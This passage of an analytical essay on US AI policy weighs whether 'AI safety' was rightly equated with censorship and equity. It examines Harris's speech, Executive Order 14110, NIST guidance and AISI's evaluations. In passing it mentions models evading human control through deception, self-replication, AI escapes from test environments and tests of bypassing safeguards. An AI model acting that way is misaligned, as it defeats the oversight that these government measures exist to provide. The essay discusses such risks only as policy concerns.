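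In *The Dial of Progress*, Mowshowitz (2023) had already suggested why a clever person might write this way. Some advocates of technology picture public debate as a single dial that turns progress up or down. They think that accepting any one kind of caution as reasonable would turn the dial down, so they oppose every kind and regard the differences as irrelevant. This explanation fits the manifesto well, but Andreessen may sincerely think that all these movements share a hostility to technology. In that case, he was wrong about them but not careless of the truth.

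Honest but motivated error means that people believed safety was equivalent to censorship, and examined that belief less closely because it suited them. Evidence for this would be that they said the same in private, that their sources misled them, and that at least some changed their minds when someone explained the issue. AE Studio reported something like this. It said that after its staff told Republican policymakers how little anyone understands about how AI models work internally, the policymakers came to see the matter as "a big deal", and some proposed more money for AISI. The company chose whom to meet and had a programme to promote, so its account is weak evidence about Republicans in general, but the reaction it describes sounds much more like unfamiliarity than deceit.

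Members of the wider public who equate AI safety with censorship are most likely making an honest mistake. *Public-facing censorship is safety theater*, one of the warnings of 2022, had already described this public misunderstanding. Television probably spread it. Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, found that Fox News has presented AI risk mainly as a Chinese threat, as ideological overreach by the left, and as a matter of individual responsibility. Whatever the presenters believed, a viewer could honestly come to equate the two from such coverage. Officials with expert staff have less of an excuse. One of them is David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who attacked safety advocates in 2025 and 2026.

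### Did the government forfeit the distinction?

The policy analyst Dean Ball made the best case for the conservatives in *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* (2024). He wrote that many Republicans saw AI safety as a progressive cultural cause or another attempt at "big tech censorship", and that they were "not wholly wrong". NIST's framework for managing AI risk sorted bias into three categories and advised developers to consult environmental and advocacy groups about equity and the planet. The Biden administration pointed to the framework in its order and in guidance to agencies, and state legislators cited it in laws against bias and even in SB 1047. Vice President Harris had called deepfakes and facial recognition "existential" threats. It is hard to see why conservatives were obliged to keep these terms separate if the government itself didn't.

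Defenders of this view reply that when officials blur a distinction, they can give others good reason to oppose the whole package, but they don't make every description of it true. A senator may reasonably vote against a defence budget because of an unrelated amendment on school lunches. If he then tells voters that the budget's submarine funding is for school lunches, he has told them something false, and the colleagues who attached the amendment did not make him say it.

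Ball kept the distinction. He condemned the Biden approach as "everything is everything" but said in the same essay that catastrophic risk merited serious scientific study, which he thought Republicans could do better. The Trump administration later drew the distinction too. In its AI Action Plan, it told NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk framework, as Brookings reported, but the plan still addressed biological, nuclear and cyber risks, as Lawfare noted.

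The reply is much weaker against voters than against officials, lobbyists and investors, who have the staff to read a long document and some power over what happens to its parts. It also doesn't answer conservatives who accept the distinction but still want the government kept out. In May 2026, a writer for The Washington Stand, a Christian conservative outlet, agreed that AI-assisted bioweapons and cyberwarfare are genuine national security concerns. But the writer warned against letting any administration vet AI models, citing the tax authorities' past scrutiny of conservative groups.

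## The view that the broad definition of safety was right

Vice President Kamala Harris deliberately joined the equity, content harms and frontier risk agendas, and people who share her view think the government did nothing wrong. She gave her reasons in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she attended Britain's AI safety summit. She began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons, which she said "demand global action", then turned to harms people were already suffering. If an old man loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfakes, a father sent to prison because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy whose citizens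 can't tell fact from fiction. She argued that AI safety therefore had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

Harris's office knew that others wanted a narrower definition. *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023) relayed a background note acknowledging that "many voices" wanted an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats. Harris used her visit to argue for adding bias, discrimination and misinformation, and believed that governments "can and must address both". So Yudkowsky was right that people were deliberately broadening the term. But the note gives no sign that they wanted to stop work on extinction risk. In the same speech, Harris announced the creation of AISI and said that developers would have to give the government their safety test results.

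The note also described Harris's vision as one where "we restrict the spread of mis and disinformation". She left that line out of the speech, and instead mentioned tools to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. Labelling fakes is much milder than suppressing them, but a conservative who suspected that safety meant censorship could have found support in the note without distorting it much.

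### Was safety always broad?

Alondra Nelson claimed that the broad meaning of safety came first, and she complained to Albergotti that Britain's new institute had tried to confine safety to technical problems with future systems. She had already criticised the technical approach in July 2023, in *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). It called for a sociotechnical approach, which examines the people and institutions around a system as well as its software. Lazar and Nelson also objected that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

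Britain defined safety more broadly than Nelson suggested. Fearnley and Habli quote its institute as counting "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination" among the matters relevant to safety, and the discussion paper for the British government's summit covered fairness and disruption to labour markets. John Tasioulas, who directs an AI ethics institute at Oxford, complained that the summit's declaration had stretched safety to include "Pretty much all values under the sun". This undermines Nelson's contrast but also helps her case, because Britain had a Conservative government at the time, so the broad definition can't have been merely a project of American progressives. The definition has also lasted, as the *International AI Safety Report*, which many governments back, often treats safety as managing every kind of risk from advanced AI, according to *AI Safety vs. AI Security*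 (2025).

Her claim about the distant past is harder to defend. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) favor a broad definition, but they concede that "AI safety" has referred to catastrophic risks for as long as the phrase has existed.

The best evidence for an older, broader field is *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), which reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction. The largest group concerned "noise and outliers", such as a classifier that fails when its training data contains wrong labels. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering, even though they then dropped papers with no stated safety purpose. Their results show that safety was broad in the engineering sense, but not that people who studied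 faulty classifiers thought of unfair loans as the same subject.

### Common causes

Nelson's conclusion doesn't depend on her history of the term, since a word can acquire a better meaning than it started with. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make that argument at length, proposing that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They judge a definition by whether it explains what the field's research has in common and whether it helps reduce harm.

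Defenders of the broad definition argue that research on the different harms overlaps. Their best example is that a language model produces hate speech for the same reason it produces bomb-making instructions: both were in the text it learned from. They add that some catastrophes would be larger versions of familiar harms. For example, AI could undermine elections until people permanently lose political power. Most technical safety research also uses existing models, and a method for seeing how a model reaches its answers could expose either a prejudice or a plan to deceive.

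Developers also release systems that neither they nor anyone else can test very well. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh closely examined the 163 AI ethics and AI safety papers in their larger sample that seriously engaged with the other field or tried to combine the two. About three quarters of the papers from each field discussed what tests of AI can establish. An ethics paper observed that many benchmarks never clearly define what they measure. A safety paper warned that a probe meant to detect whether a model holds a sentence to be true might only be detecting the word "not". In both cases the problem is that a test may not measure what it is supposed to, and a regulator who relies on test results has to address that problem whether the danger is discrimination or a weapon.

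Separate teams can also undo each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech made language models more biased against marginalised groups. A team that measured only toxicity would have judged those methods successful.

But research that combines the two fields mostly discusses whose values an AI system should follow, which is the part of the subject that conservatives trusted least. About 31% of the 59 papers that best combined the fields dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of those that ignored the other field. None of the 59 dealt with making models robust against attack. The fields do share common ground, but it includes little of the work that would be easiest to defend to a sceptical Republican.

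### Common tools

In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) proposed policies based on the overlap. She wanted compulsory testing against attacks for any AI system that could affect people's safety or rights, independent bodies to audit models and repeat companies' experiments, and a confidential database of near misses like the one in aviation. All of these could serve both purposes. An auditor with access to a model can check whether it treats job applicants unequally and whether it helps with pathogens, and a reporting system can record both wrongful arrests and AI systems' escapes from test environments.

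One objection is that fixes for today's systems won't work on a superintelligent one. Kasirzadeh replied that safety engineering has always advanced in small steps, and that inspections of early aircraft grew into today's strict standards over decades of learning from failure. That is a good answer for most harms, but engineers learned much of what they know about aviation safety from crashes, and nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone. For the worst cases, her argument therefore depends on near misses being frequent and informative enough to learn from.

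Her examples also show that fields can share methods without sharing an institution. She recommended borrowing from the Federal Aviation Administration, the Food and Drug Administration and NIST's work on cybersecurity. Aircraft, drugs and computer networks all benefit from backups, constant monitoring and rules that change with the evidence, yet no one proposes putting them under one agency or one name. The government could have required audits for discrimination in one order and audits for weapons risks in another, and let the same specialists advise on both.

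Harding and Kirk-Giannini would object to that much separation. They think researchers should share conferences and AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, because separation lets people neglect good work for arbitrary reasons. To show this, they compare a research community that backs whatever would reduce harm the most with one that considers only catastrophes. The first does better, but only by definition. A real agency with a broad remit might instead divide its money among the groups that lobby it, or fund whatever is in the news.

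They also answer the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophe. Work on catastrophic risk would lose its automatic priority, they say, but would keep its place if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. They openly admit that they suspect it would not, which is what someone in Yudkowsky's position would fear.

Other scholars accept a broader meaning of safety, but one much narrower than Harris's. *Risk of What* supports extending safety beyond physical injury but opposes adding systemic harms, which are harms to whole communities or social structures, because safety engineers would then have to prevent a huge range of bad outcomes with methods that were not designed for them. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and safety in AI, illustrates the difficulty with the question of whether air pollution is a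 matter of car safety. Exhaust harms people, but expertise in testing brakes is of little use in dealing with it.

### People harmed now

Harris and Nelson also made a moral argument for the broad definition. They argued that a policy confined to disasters that may never happen does nothing for people AI has already harmed, such as a man who has lost his health cover because of it. Some ethics researchers go further and say that talk of extinction draws attention away from these people.

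The evidence for that stronger claim is thin. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people misjudge AI, reports that Hoes and Gilardi exposed people to stories about existential risk and found that they worried more about catastrophe but no less about present harms. The review adds that such stories may or may not affect how institutions allocate money and attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction caused the investment boom, since ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. It also notes that companies show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

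The moral argument does not depend on the claim about distraction, because a narrow policy would not address the man's problem even if everyone sympathised with him. But the argument shows only that the government should have acted on both kinds of harm. Harris said in London that many existing laws on privacy and consumer protection already applied to AI companies. If those laws were too weak, a separate order on discrimination would have helped the man just as much as a section in an order on safety.

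### Criticism from the left

Two weeks after the speech, Chen warned his own side against the word "safety", using an example from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American prisons. President Truman's administration promoted racial equality as a "right to safety and security", and promised to protect Black Americans from "lawless violence" by white mobs. In Murakawa's account, this made lawful violence by the state seem legitimate. Reformers focused on modernising the police and making procedures fair, and the prisons grew.

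Chen expected something similar to happen with AI. Activists who wanted to challenge constant surveillance and the declining power of workers would end up running audits and checking compliance instead. A company could pass every audit and keep collecting data and monitoring its staff.

The best defenders of the broad definition partly confirm Chen's fear. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions about power and legitimacy fall mostly outside AI safety, even on their generous definition, because they are not naturally questions about harm. They also place justice for people AI has already harmed mostly outside it. Chen could reasonably doubt that the full spectrum includes much of what concerns him.

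Others on his side disagreed about tactics. His own institute, Data & Society, recommended Lazar and Nelson's article in a reading list, *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* describes human rights advocates who wanted to reclaim the discussion of safety for neglected perspectives. Many of them had campaigned against facial recognition. None of these people sounds as if they had taken control of the safety agenda. Chen saw the people worried about extinction as a rich and well-connected group that increasingly set the terms of the debate, while Solana looked at the same events and thought the people obsessed with diversity were winning.

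### Would a narrow programme have had enough support?

Even if Harris's definition was right, it may have been politically unwise. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't consider this, though their second test requires them to. If the broad definition led half of Congress to reject testing AI models for weapons risks, it would have failed to reduce harm.

Supporters of the broad definition reply that a narrow programme would have had too little support. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warned in their 2025 review that tying safety to extinction creates resistance among people who don't believe the predictions, and Kasirzadeh thought it made practical lawmakers suspect science fiction. She expected a broader approach to attract experts in software security, ethics and engineering, and its visible near-term benefits to help sustain investment against distant dangers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs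 normies* similarly argues that people worried about existential risk raised the alarm before building a coalition with broad appeal. Bristow and colleagues found a basis for such a coalition, since both camps supported many of the same policies. Chen disliked the result of joining the issues but called it "smart politics" and explained it as a normal way to hold interest groups together.

This reply is serious, but it fits legislation better than an executive order, which a president can sign without a vote in Congress. Harris did say she wanted laws to follow, but Congress passed no broad AI law before Biden left office, so the coalition never delivered the legislation it was most needed for. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which left discrimination out. The governor's veto and the state's large Democratic majority make that weak evidence about Washington, but it shows that a narrow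 bill could win votes.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's later paper explains why the choice was difficult. Researchers may protect their funding from political polarisation by staying out of each other's disputes, but groups can form a broad coalition and present a united front to regulators if they work alongside each other without settling their differences. An administration can't get the full benefit of both approaches.

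The administration could still have chosen its examples more carefully. Nelson defended the broad definition to Albergotti by citing young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and algorithmic surveillance of workers, and said that all of these concerns had some bipartisan support. Harris mentioned none of them in her London speech, where she spoke of biased facial recognition and misinformation. A definition based on Nelson's examples would have been just as broad but much harder to mistake for a plan to control what Americans could say.

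## What the federal documents joined and what they kept apart

Harris declared in London that safety covered everything, but her speech was not binding. The documents the administration issued between October 2022 and October 2024 show more precisely which concerns it joined. Nearly all of them put several concerns side by side. A few combined frontier risk and bias in a single test, and those documents were voluntary. There is very little evidence that officials worked on weapons risk in order to advance equity or control speech.

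### Guides and promises before the order

OSTP, the White House science office, published the AI Bill of Rights as a guide for automated systems that could affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical needs. Its five principles are safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. None of them deals with weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. In its launch statement, OSTP presented the document as a way to protect civil rights and gave people who used the guide a contact address that began with "ai-equity".

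The AI Bill of Rights doesn't cover frontier risk, so it didn't bundle that risk with anything else. But its vocabulary may have added to the confusion. Under the heading of safety, OSTP asked developers to consult "diverse communities", test systems before release, monitor them afterwards and be ready to withdraw them. Under the heading of discrimination, it asked for "proactive equity assessments" and continued testing for disparities between groups, in a passage that the privacy group EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited AI Bill of Rights Document* (2022) quotes. Anyone who learned from the document what the administration meant by a safe AI system would have expected "AI safety" to be a branch of civil rights policy.

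Like the guide, the AI Risk Management Framework that NIST released in January 2023 was voluntary. One of its chapters, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven traits of a trustworthy system. It should work reliably, be safe, withstand attacks and failures, be open to scrutiny, give results that people can understand, protect privacy, and be "fair with harmful bias managed". The list separates safety from fairness but treats both as parts of trustworthiness. NIST also told developers to balance the seven traits for each use of a system, so a company that followed the framework would weigh safety and bias in one review. This was only a loose shared test, because NIST didn't set a passing standard.

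Biden later used the words "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy" in the title of his executive order, so officials who wanted it to cover bias could cite "trustworthy", while those concerned about weapons could cite "safe" and "secure".

The companies went further than NIST. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more joined in September, bringing the total to the 15 that Security Magazine mentioned. The companies promised to red-team their models and to give significant attention to chemical, biological and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; a model's use of tools, including its capacity to control physical systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias and discrimination. This was a shared test for security and societal risks. A company that checked only for pathogens and hacking would have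 broken its promise, though no law would have punished it.

### Who wrote the order

People with very different aims lobbied for the executive order at the same time. In August 2023, officials went to two hacking conferences in Las Vegas to launch a contest with nearly $20 million in prizes for AI that finds software flaws. *Advocates Call for White House Action on AI Harms* (Miller, 2023) reports that civil society groups used the same events to press the White House about AI's harms. Barack Obama, who helped shape the order, contacted both company leaders and advocacy groups, according to *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order* (Good Morning America, 2023).

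The order's equity language was already in a draft that leaked three days before the signing. The draft, described in Axios' *Draft AI executive order features civil rights, immigration* (2023), included a promise of "engagement with affected communities, and rigorous regulation", and the same words appear in the final text. Fortune (2023) reported that Biden went through the order with his aides in a meeting scheduled for 30 minutes that lasted 70. In the months before, his cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI twice.

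The most disputed part of this history is how much the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the government, contributed to the executive order. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on section 4, which covers safety and security. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. A RAND spokesperson had said that its role was limited to initial recommendations for some provisions.

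If Cruz was right about the drafting, national security specialists helped write the part on frontier risk, while other people presumably wrote the civil rights sections. That looks more like separate agendas in one document than a single project. Cruz drew the opposite conclusion. He pointed out that the Department of Homeland Security had hired RAND for research on misinformation in 2021 and 2022, and that an April 2024 RAND paper had suggested requirements for "basic content moderation regimes".

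This is a real link between the two kinds of work, and it would be better evidence of a shared purpose than shared wording. But RAND is a large institute with many contracts, and the paper came out almost six months after the order. The letter doesn't show that the people who studied misinformation also wrote section 4, let alone that they wrote it to control speech.

Matheny had worked in the White House in 2021 and 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that he brought in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University research centre to help with AI policy. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, had given the centre $97 million over three years. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and the senior White House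 staff.

Buchanan, by then the White House's AI adviser, publicly defended the breadth of the order Biden signed, though his background might have led him to want one on frontier risk alone. In Popular Science's *Here's what to know about President Biden's sweeping AI executive order*, he said AI policy was "like running a decathlon", because the government couldn't pick which events to enter. It had to handle safety and security, civil rights and equity, and the protection of workers and consumers. The comparison is a fair defence of a long document but not of a joint test, since the events in a decathlon are held separately.

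### What Executive Order 14110 required

The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and joins equity, content harms and frontier risk mostly in the first three. In section 1, Biden warned in a single sentence that irresponsible use of AI could worsen "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation", displace workers, stifle competition and endanger national security. In section 2, he set out eight principles. Under equity, he said his administration "cannot—and will not—tolerate" the use of AI against people who already lack equal opportunity, and he tied this to a February 2023 order on racial equity. Even under safety, a principle mostly about national security, he called for systems that are "ethically developed" and for labels on AI-made content.

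A reader who stopped there could reasonably have concluded that the administration saw all this as one subject. The topics are much more separate in the instructions to agencies, which take up almost all the rest. They were also separate in the White House's fact sheet, which Keegan (2023) annotated in *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address*. It had one heading for "New Standards for AI Safety and Security" and another for equity and civil rights.

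Section 4.2 contains the order's main new duties for AI developers. It relies on the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Biden told the Department of Commerce to make companies that were developing dual-use foundation models report three things:

- their training of such models, and how they protected it from theft or sabotage
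- who held the models' weights, the numbers that determine a trained model's output, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response

The definition of a dual-use foundation model in section 3(k) excludes most AI, such as a biased hiring tool. The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, work across a wide range of contexts, and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Adding safeguards would not exempt a model from the definition.

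Until Commerce wrote a more precise rule, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full speed throughout, would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days. These thresholds measure computing power, not what a model says or whom it disadvantages.

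The order also lists the red-team results that companies had to report before NIST issued its own guidance, covering biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools "to influence real or virtual events", and self-replication. This list closely resembles the one in the companies' July commitments but omits the item on bias and discrimination. When officials turned the promise into a legal duty, they kept only the frontier risks. This omission is the best evidence in the order that its drafters could distinguish frontier risk from bias and acted on that distinction.

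(The phrase about influencing events is unfortunate. A suspicious reader could take it to mean propaganda. The matching item in the July commitments is about models that operate tools and physical systems, which is probably what the drafters meant.)

Several other commands in section 4 concerned frontier risk. Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. He told agencies that fund life-science research to require their grantees to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

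Section 7 covers civil rights and uses weaker language. The attorney general had to coordinate the enforcement of existing laws, call a meeting of civil rights officials and report on AI in criminal justice. The Department of Labor had to publish guidance for federal contractors on hiring software. Biden only "encouraged" the regulators of housing and consumer finance to consider requiring lenders to check their models for bias. Some of these provisions could matter a great deal to a landlord or a benefits office, but none gave an official any say over how OpenAI or Google trained a general-purpose model.

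The separation between the sections isn't perfect, though. The full text in the Federal Register has at least three places where it gives way.

Section 4.5 puts synthetic content, meaning images, sound and text that AI has made or altered, under the same safety and security heading as weapons. Its measures are mild. Commerce had to report on ways to label and detect such content and to stop AI from producing sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. Agencies would then label what the government itself published. The section did not require anyone to take down false content, but critics were right that it treated a content harm as a safety issue.

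In section 8 of the order, Biden told the health department to set up an "AI safety program" that would track clinical errors, including harm to patients "through bias or discrimination". The programme was about hospitals and had no connection with frontier risk, but its name is a clear official use of "AI safety" in the broad sense that includes bias.

The third place is in section 10, on the government's own use of AI. It called for recommendations to agencies on testing generative AI for "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs". A critic could readily cite this list as proof that Washington regarded inflammatory speech as a kind of unsafe output. The list applied to agencies and not to the public, but the same section dealt with AI that agencies bought, and a company that sells to the government may well prefer to train one model for all its customers. Purchasing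 was therefore a plausible way for equity policy to affect private chatbots, and a more direct one than anything in section 4.

Two clauses count against a shared purpose. One required the Department of Energy to develop tools for testing whether models could create nuclear, biological, chemical and similar threats, "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". The other put a similar limit on Homeland Security's work on such weapons. The drafters were probably trying to reassure people that the government wouldn't use the tests to build weapons, so the clauses are weak evidence of the drafters' views on speech. Read literally, though, the clauses forbade officials to use that work for anything else.

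### Could a finding of bias have become reportable?

Someone who suspected that the government wanted to police models for bias could connect the order's broad definition of red-teaming with its reporting duty like this:

1. Under section 3(d), red-teaming includes looking for discriminatory outputs.
2. Under section 4.1(a)(ii), NIST must write guidelines for red-teaming, especially of dual-use foundation models.
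3. Under section 4.2(a)(i)(C), companies must report how those models perform in "relevant" red-team tests based on NIST's guidelines.
4. If NIST's guidelines told developers to test for discrimination, developers would have to report the results.

This is a good argument about what the text allowed. A company could have replied that bias tests weren't "relevant" to a reporting duty based on a defence law, and it might have won. But nothing in the order expressly stopped NIST from including bias tests. The drafters didn't use a narrower definition of red-teaming in section 4, which could have excluded them.

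The consequences would have been smaller than critics feared. Section 4.2 requires companies to hand over information, but it doesn't let officials block a release or order a company to change a model's answers. Popular Science wrongly said in its report on the signing that AI programs would have to meet NIST's standards before release. Buchanan had encouraged the mistake by telling the magazine that a system "needs to be safe, secure, and trustworthy" before its public release. Conservatives who also mistook the reporting duty for a licensing requirement weren't being unusually careless, since a general-interest magazine had made the same mistake on the day of the signing.

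In July 2024, NIST's new institute, AISI, published the first draft of the red-teaming guidance, which was narrower than the definition permitted. A note in the draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), cites section 4.1(a)(ii), the clause on which the reports depended. The draft is about people who deliberately misuse models. NIST's announcement gave biological weapons, cyberattacks and sexual images of children or of unwilling adults as examples. The images are a content harm, but even Andreessen thought platforms should restrict images of that kind. The draft is not about discrimination, and according to a law-firm summary for clients, Mondaq's *NIST Issues New AI Risk Mitigation Guidelines and Software*, it did not discuss other types of risk.

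The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, complained that this was too narrow. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), MIRI welcomed the draft but pointed out that AISI would also need guidance on accidents and misaligned models. So AISI had left out part of frontier risk as well as bias.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January 2025, with new appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks. NIST's accompanying notice, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), described the subject as risks to "public safety and national security" and invited comments until 15 March. Trump revoked the order before the comment period closed, so NIST never finished the guidance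 that could have made findings of bias reportable.

Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 that would have required developers above the computing thresholds to send notices every quarter. It was still a proposal in mid-November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. The order's interim reporting duty had applied to companies since early that year. The interim list of what they had to report did not include bias, but the reports were confidential, so outsiders can't rule out that a company mentioned it.

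In the same month as AISI's first draft, NIST published a different document that defines red-teaming as a search for "inaccurate, harmful, or discriminatory outputs". A footnote shows that NIST wrote it under section 4.1(a)(i)(A) and not under section 4.1(a)(ii), so it isn't the guidance that governed the reports, though a reader could easily mistake it for that. Whether a test for discrimination could have legal consequences therefore depended on which subsection the guidance came under, a distinction that voters could hardly be expected to notice. Cruz, who had committee staff who could have checked this, told RAND that companies would have to report how well they conformed with "NIST's woke AI 'safety' standards".

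### Guidance after the order

In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies, issued rules on the government's own use of AI. Center for American Progress' *The White House* (2024) quotes the rules as requiring "specific minimum risk management practices" for uses that affect the public's rights and safety. OMB divided these uses into "rights-impacting" systems, such as those that help decide who receives a benefit, and "safety-impacting" systems, such as those that help control a dam or a vehicle. Agencies had to test and monitor both kinds. They also had to look for discrimination, tell people about the system's decisions and give them a way to appeal, but only for rights-impacting systems.

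OMB distinguished safety from equity more clearly than anyone else in the administration. But it was thinking of accidents with machinery, not frontier risk, so its guidance gave "safety" yet another meaning. The order told OMB to draw on the AI Bill of Rights, and OMB's guidance made practices that were voluntary in 2022 compulsory for agencies less than two years later. Conservatives who expected voluntary guidance to become binding had at least this example, even though the rules applied only to the government.

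The document that most resembles the critics' picture is the one with the confusing definition, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a profile that applies the earlier framework to generative AI. It lists twelve risks:

1. information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. confabulation, or confidently stated falsehoods
3. dangerous, violent or hateful content
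4. loss of data privacy
5. environmental impacts
6. harmful bias or homogenization, which means overly uniform output
7. poor arrangements between people and AI, such as relying on it too much
8. threats to information integrity, including misinformation and disinformation
9. threats to information security, including easier cyberattacks
10. violations of intellectual property
11. obscene, degrading or abusive content
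12. poorly vetted parts from other suppliers

In its voluntary profile, NIST numbered the risks without ranking them, so nerve gas and carbon emissions appear in the same list, which Cruz soon quoted in the Senate. Some of the suggested procedures also cover more than one risk. For example, NIST advised companies to monitor released systems for "confabulation, CBRN, or cyber risks", where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also recommended demographically diverse red teams. A company that followed this advice would have had one programme for false statements, bias and weapons, so the profile joined these risks in testing as well as in its list.

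NIST matched each risk to the traits from its 2023 framework. It labelled hateful content, information integrity and environmental impacts as matters of safety, but put harmful bias under fairness and reliability instead. So by NIST's own scheme, it is true that the government had turned content rules into safety, but the common complaint that it had done the same with equity is wrong.

The profile is also weaker on frontier risk than the length of its list suggests. NIST left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems, so the list has no entry for a model that escapes human control. On weapons, NIST cited the research available at the time, which had found that chatbots gave would-be attackers little help beyond what a search engine could. Someone who read only this document could have concluded that the government had better evidence for bias than for catastrophe, and wondered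 why catastrophe was listed first.

The administration eventually produced a document devoted mainly to security, the national security memorandum on AI that the order had called for. Biden signed it in October 2024, less than two weeks before the election. It made AISI the main contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models, and directed the institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release. The institute's second draft quotes the memorandum's instruction to write guidance on risks to "safety, security, and trustworthiness", so the old three-part phrase remained in use. The memorandum also directed security agencies to guard against discrimination in their own use of AI, but it dealt mostly with weapons, cyberattacks and competition with other countries. It came too late to change what most people thought of Biden's policy.

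| Document | Concerns covered | Who had to act, and how | Closest joining of frontier risk with equity or content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Bill of Rights, October 2022 | Equity, privacy, reliability | Nobody; a voluntary guide | None, since it omits frontier risk |
| NIST's risk framework, January 2023 | Seven traits, including safety, security and fairness | Nobody; voluntary | Loose shared test |
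| Companies' commitments, July 2023 | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication, bias, labelling of AI content | Companies that signed, by public promise | Shared test |
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.2, October 2023 | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of control | Developers of the largest models and owners of large clusters, by law | Possible shared test that never took effect |
| Executive Order 14110, other sections | Equity, synthetic content, jobs, privacy, biosecurity and more | Mainly federal agencies, by presidential instruction | Shared document |
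| OMB guidance, March 2024 | Rights and physical safety in government use of AI | Federal agencies, by binding rules | None, since it omits frontier risk |
| NIST's generative AI profile, July 2024 | Twelve risks, from weapons to copyright | Nobody; voluntary | Shared test |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Weapons, cyberattacks, military and intelligence use, bias in agencies' systems | Security agencies and AISI, by presidential instruction; companies could volunteer | Shared document |

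The table shows that officials combined bias and weapons most closely in documents where compliance was voluntary, and kept them apart in section 4.2, the one place where they compelled AI developers to do something. Critics who said that the government was forcing companies to meet equity standards in the name of safety were therefore wrong about the law. But the voluntary documents were easier to read than section 4.2, companies took them seriously, and a developer that wanted good relations with the White House would not have treated them as optional.

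### What AISI was told to do and what it tested

The order doesn't mention AISI. NIST set up the institute to continue the work the order had started, and gave it a broad remit. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the remit covered research on measuring AI safety, evaluations of models, and guidelines on reducing risk, including ways to authenticate content and detect synthetic material. The White House's advisory committee wanted it to cover bias as well.

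The published tests of 2024 were much narrower. In August AISI signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In November AISI and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and whether its safeguards could be bypassed. In December they published an evaluation of OpenAI's o1 that covered biology, cyberattacks and software. Neither evaluation had a section on discrimination, hate speech, misinformation or political slant.

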